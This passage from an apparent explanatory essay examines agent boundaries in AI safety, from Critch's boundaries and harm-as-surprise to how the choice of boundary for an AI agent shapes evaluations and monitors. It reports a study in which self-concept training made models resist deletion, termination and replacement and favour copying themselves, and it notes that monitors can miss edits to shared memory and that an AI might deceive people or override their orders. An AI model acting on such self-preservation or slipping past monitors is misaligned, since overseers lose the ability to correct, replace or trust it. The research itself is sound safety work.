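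Consent is harder still to handle. Davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that enforced boundaries too strictly would prevent the operation. Davidad would like "boundary protocols", rules by which people can open their boundaries to others. He attributes the idea to Critch, but says he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes davidad as saying that his plan probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket, although it could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics.

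### Harm as surprise

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, define harm by what happens inside a boundary instead of what crosses it. The harm to an agent at time t is

harm(t) = −log P(d)

where d is the data the agent has at that time and P is the agent's own model of the world. Harm is thus surprise. In active inference, the model also describes how things should be from the agent's point of view, so surprise counts as a departure from what the agent prefers. In the earlier example of an animal whose skin is usually warm, cold does 3.32 bits of harm and warmth only 0.15.

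This definition handles hunger and untreated disease better, because both usually depart from the preferences in a person's model, wherever the cause is. It also allows surgery if the patient prefers the outcome. But an AI would have to infer each person's model of the world, and boundaries were attractive partly because they avoided such inferences about preferences. If people's models adapt to their circumstances, the measured harm to a prisoner might also shrink as the prisoner comes to expect confinement.

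Da Costa and colleagues note that the boundary in active inference usually surrounds only the brain, leaving the rest of the body outside. Under this definition, an injury to a numb arm does no harm until it affects the data in the brain. Critch's definition includes the skin in the boundary, so the injury would count as harm immediately.

As an illustration, they sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The robot chooses actions a to make this quantity small:

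D[ P(harm | a, d) ‖ preferred P(harm) ] + ambiguity

The first term compares the harm the robot expects with a distribution its designers prefer, in which low harm is more probable than high harm. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the robot's observations would be for each level of harm, so the robot has a reason to ask people how they are.

The first term has a flaw if taken literally. Suppose the designers give low harm a probability of 0.9 and high harm a probability of 0.1. An action with a 50 per cent chance of high harm then scores 0.74 bits, where lower is better. An action that rules out high harm scores 0.15 bits, and one with a 10 per cent chance of high harm scores zero because it matches the preferred distribution exactly. If the three are equally ambiguous, a robot following the formula would choose the action with a 10 per cent chance of high harm over the one that rules it out.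 Designers can shrink that chance by making the preference more extreme, but the best-scoring action would still be the one that matches the distribution, whereas people want the harm not to happen.

Da Costa and colleagues say that nobody has yet built agents that can represent other agents with different models, as their sketch requires. They also warn that such a robot might deceive people for their own good or override their orders, and suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough. A rule against crossing boundaries would be one way to impose that limit, so the two approaches may work better together than alone.

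### What an AI system consists of

*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) gives the user and the computer separate Markov blankets and treats each as part of the other's environment. A designer can model the user as the agent, or the computer, or both, or an interface between them that treats both as its environment.

AI agents of 2026 have more parts that a boundary could include or leave out. A language model's weights are the numbers set by training. Many instances can run at once from one set of weights, each with its own context window, the text the model can read at that moment. A program called a harness puts text into the context window, runs the tools that the model calls, and saves information for later.

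Developers and researchers draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on a family of models, counts each completion by the model as an action and everything that handles the result as environment, including the harness, the memory and any sub-agents to which the model delegates work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) argues instead that an agent is the model and its harness together. *Planarian* (2026), which is about saving and restoring an agent's state, counts files and running processes on the agent's own machine as environment. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) treats memory as an external store that connects the model's frozen weights to the changing environment.

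These choices are reasonable. MiniMax's boundary suits training because training changes only the weights, and the model doesn't need information about whether the harness has added to its context, shortened it or rewritten it. Like the roboticists who draw a boundary around the robot's brain, MiniMax draws one around the part it wants to improve. A company that deploys the whole agent, with its memory and its access to customers' files, has reason to draw a wider boundary.

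Critch's measures give different results depending on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. If the line runs around the model alone, the context window is its passive boundary and the generated text is its active boundary. All outside influence arrives through the context window, so infiltration is zero unless somebody alters the weights or interferes with the computation. Suppose an intruder edits the agent's memory file and the model later reads the false entry. This is an ordinary observation if the line runs around the model alone, but if it runs around the model, harness and memory together, the edit changes the viscera directly and counts as infiltration. Zero infiltration of the model is therefore no evidence that the deployed agent is secure.

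### What the label changes in an evaluation

The table shows how the choice of boundary affects a safety test.

| What the evaluator counts as the system | What the test should do | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | sample many fresh runs, in several harnesses | a harmful instruction saved in one agent's memory |
| One running instance | follow a single run from beginning to end | behaviour that appears only after a restart |
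| Instance with its tools and memory | carry memory and files over from one run to the next | plans that several agents share |
| Group of instances | run them together, with their messages and shared memory | how each would behave alone |

Whether an event is an output or an internal process depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classes editing a shared memory buffer as an action on the environment, so a monitor that checks an agent's actions should check these edits. If the system is the whole group of agents, the edit is internal, and a monitor that checks only what leaves the group will miss it. Developers may also use one instance of a model to check another's work. This check is external if each instance is a separate system, but internal if the system is the weights or the whole group.

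What an evaluator must restore to repeat a test also depends on where the boundary is drawn. They can repeat a run of the model alone by restoring the text in its context, apart from any randomness in how it generates text. To repeat a run of the whole agent, they must also restore its memory, and perhaps its files and the programs it had started. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) locates an agent's identity in the state of the system around the model, because developers can enforce it there. In its example, an assistant maintains its focus on privacy only when text about privacy is in the context window. An evaluator who tests the weights with that text always present could miss what happens when the surrounding system drops it to save space.

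Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed further boundaries. *models differ in identity propensities* lists six: one instance, the weights, all simultaneously running instances, a model's lineage across versions, a character, and the model with its memory, tools and social context. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses two views based on personas, which are stable patterns of behaviour in a model. On one view, a candidate mind is a stretch of a single instance during which a given persona is present. On the other, it includes every such stretch across all instances of the model. A persona can last longer than a conversation or change in the middle of one, so it needn't coincide with any piece of software.

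A language model can learn an answer about where its boundary lies and act on it, whereas a cup or a crab is unaffected by where an observer draws the line. *The Artificial Self* claims that self-models cause behaviour, and Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained versions of five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights, a running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and when it ends. Hao and Ho removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

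They then presented the models with written proposals to end one of these things while leaving the others unchanged. Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before training. Those that identified with a running instance rejected its termination 52 points more often, while the increase for those that identified with their goals was only 8 points. For things a model didn't identify with, resistance fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the training mostly redirected resistance towards whatever the model now identified as itself.

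Hao and Ho also told the models that an identical deployment was running elsewhere. Before training, the models called it "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. After training, the share was 70 per cent for models that identified with their weights and zero for those that identified with an instance. The table shows how often models approved two kinds of proposal.

| Proposal | Before training | Identifies with weights |
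|---|---|---|
| Shut this deployment down and hand its work to an identical one | 47% | 74% |
| Shut this deployment down and hand its work to an unrelated one | 58% | 18% |
| Make a further copy of this deployment that isn't needed | 15% | 53% |

These are answers to written scenarios, and models may behave differently when they can actually prevent a shutdown. In the scenarios, the same model seems to accept or resist shutdown depending on what would still be running afterwards. An evaluator who offered only an identical replacement would conclude that training had made these models easier to switch off, and would miss that they had become much less willing to be replaced by a different system and more willing to copy themselves. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, the trained models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.
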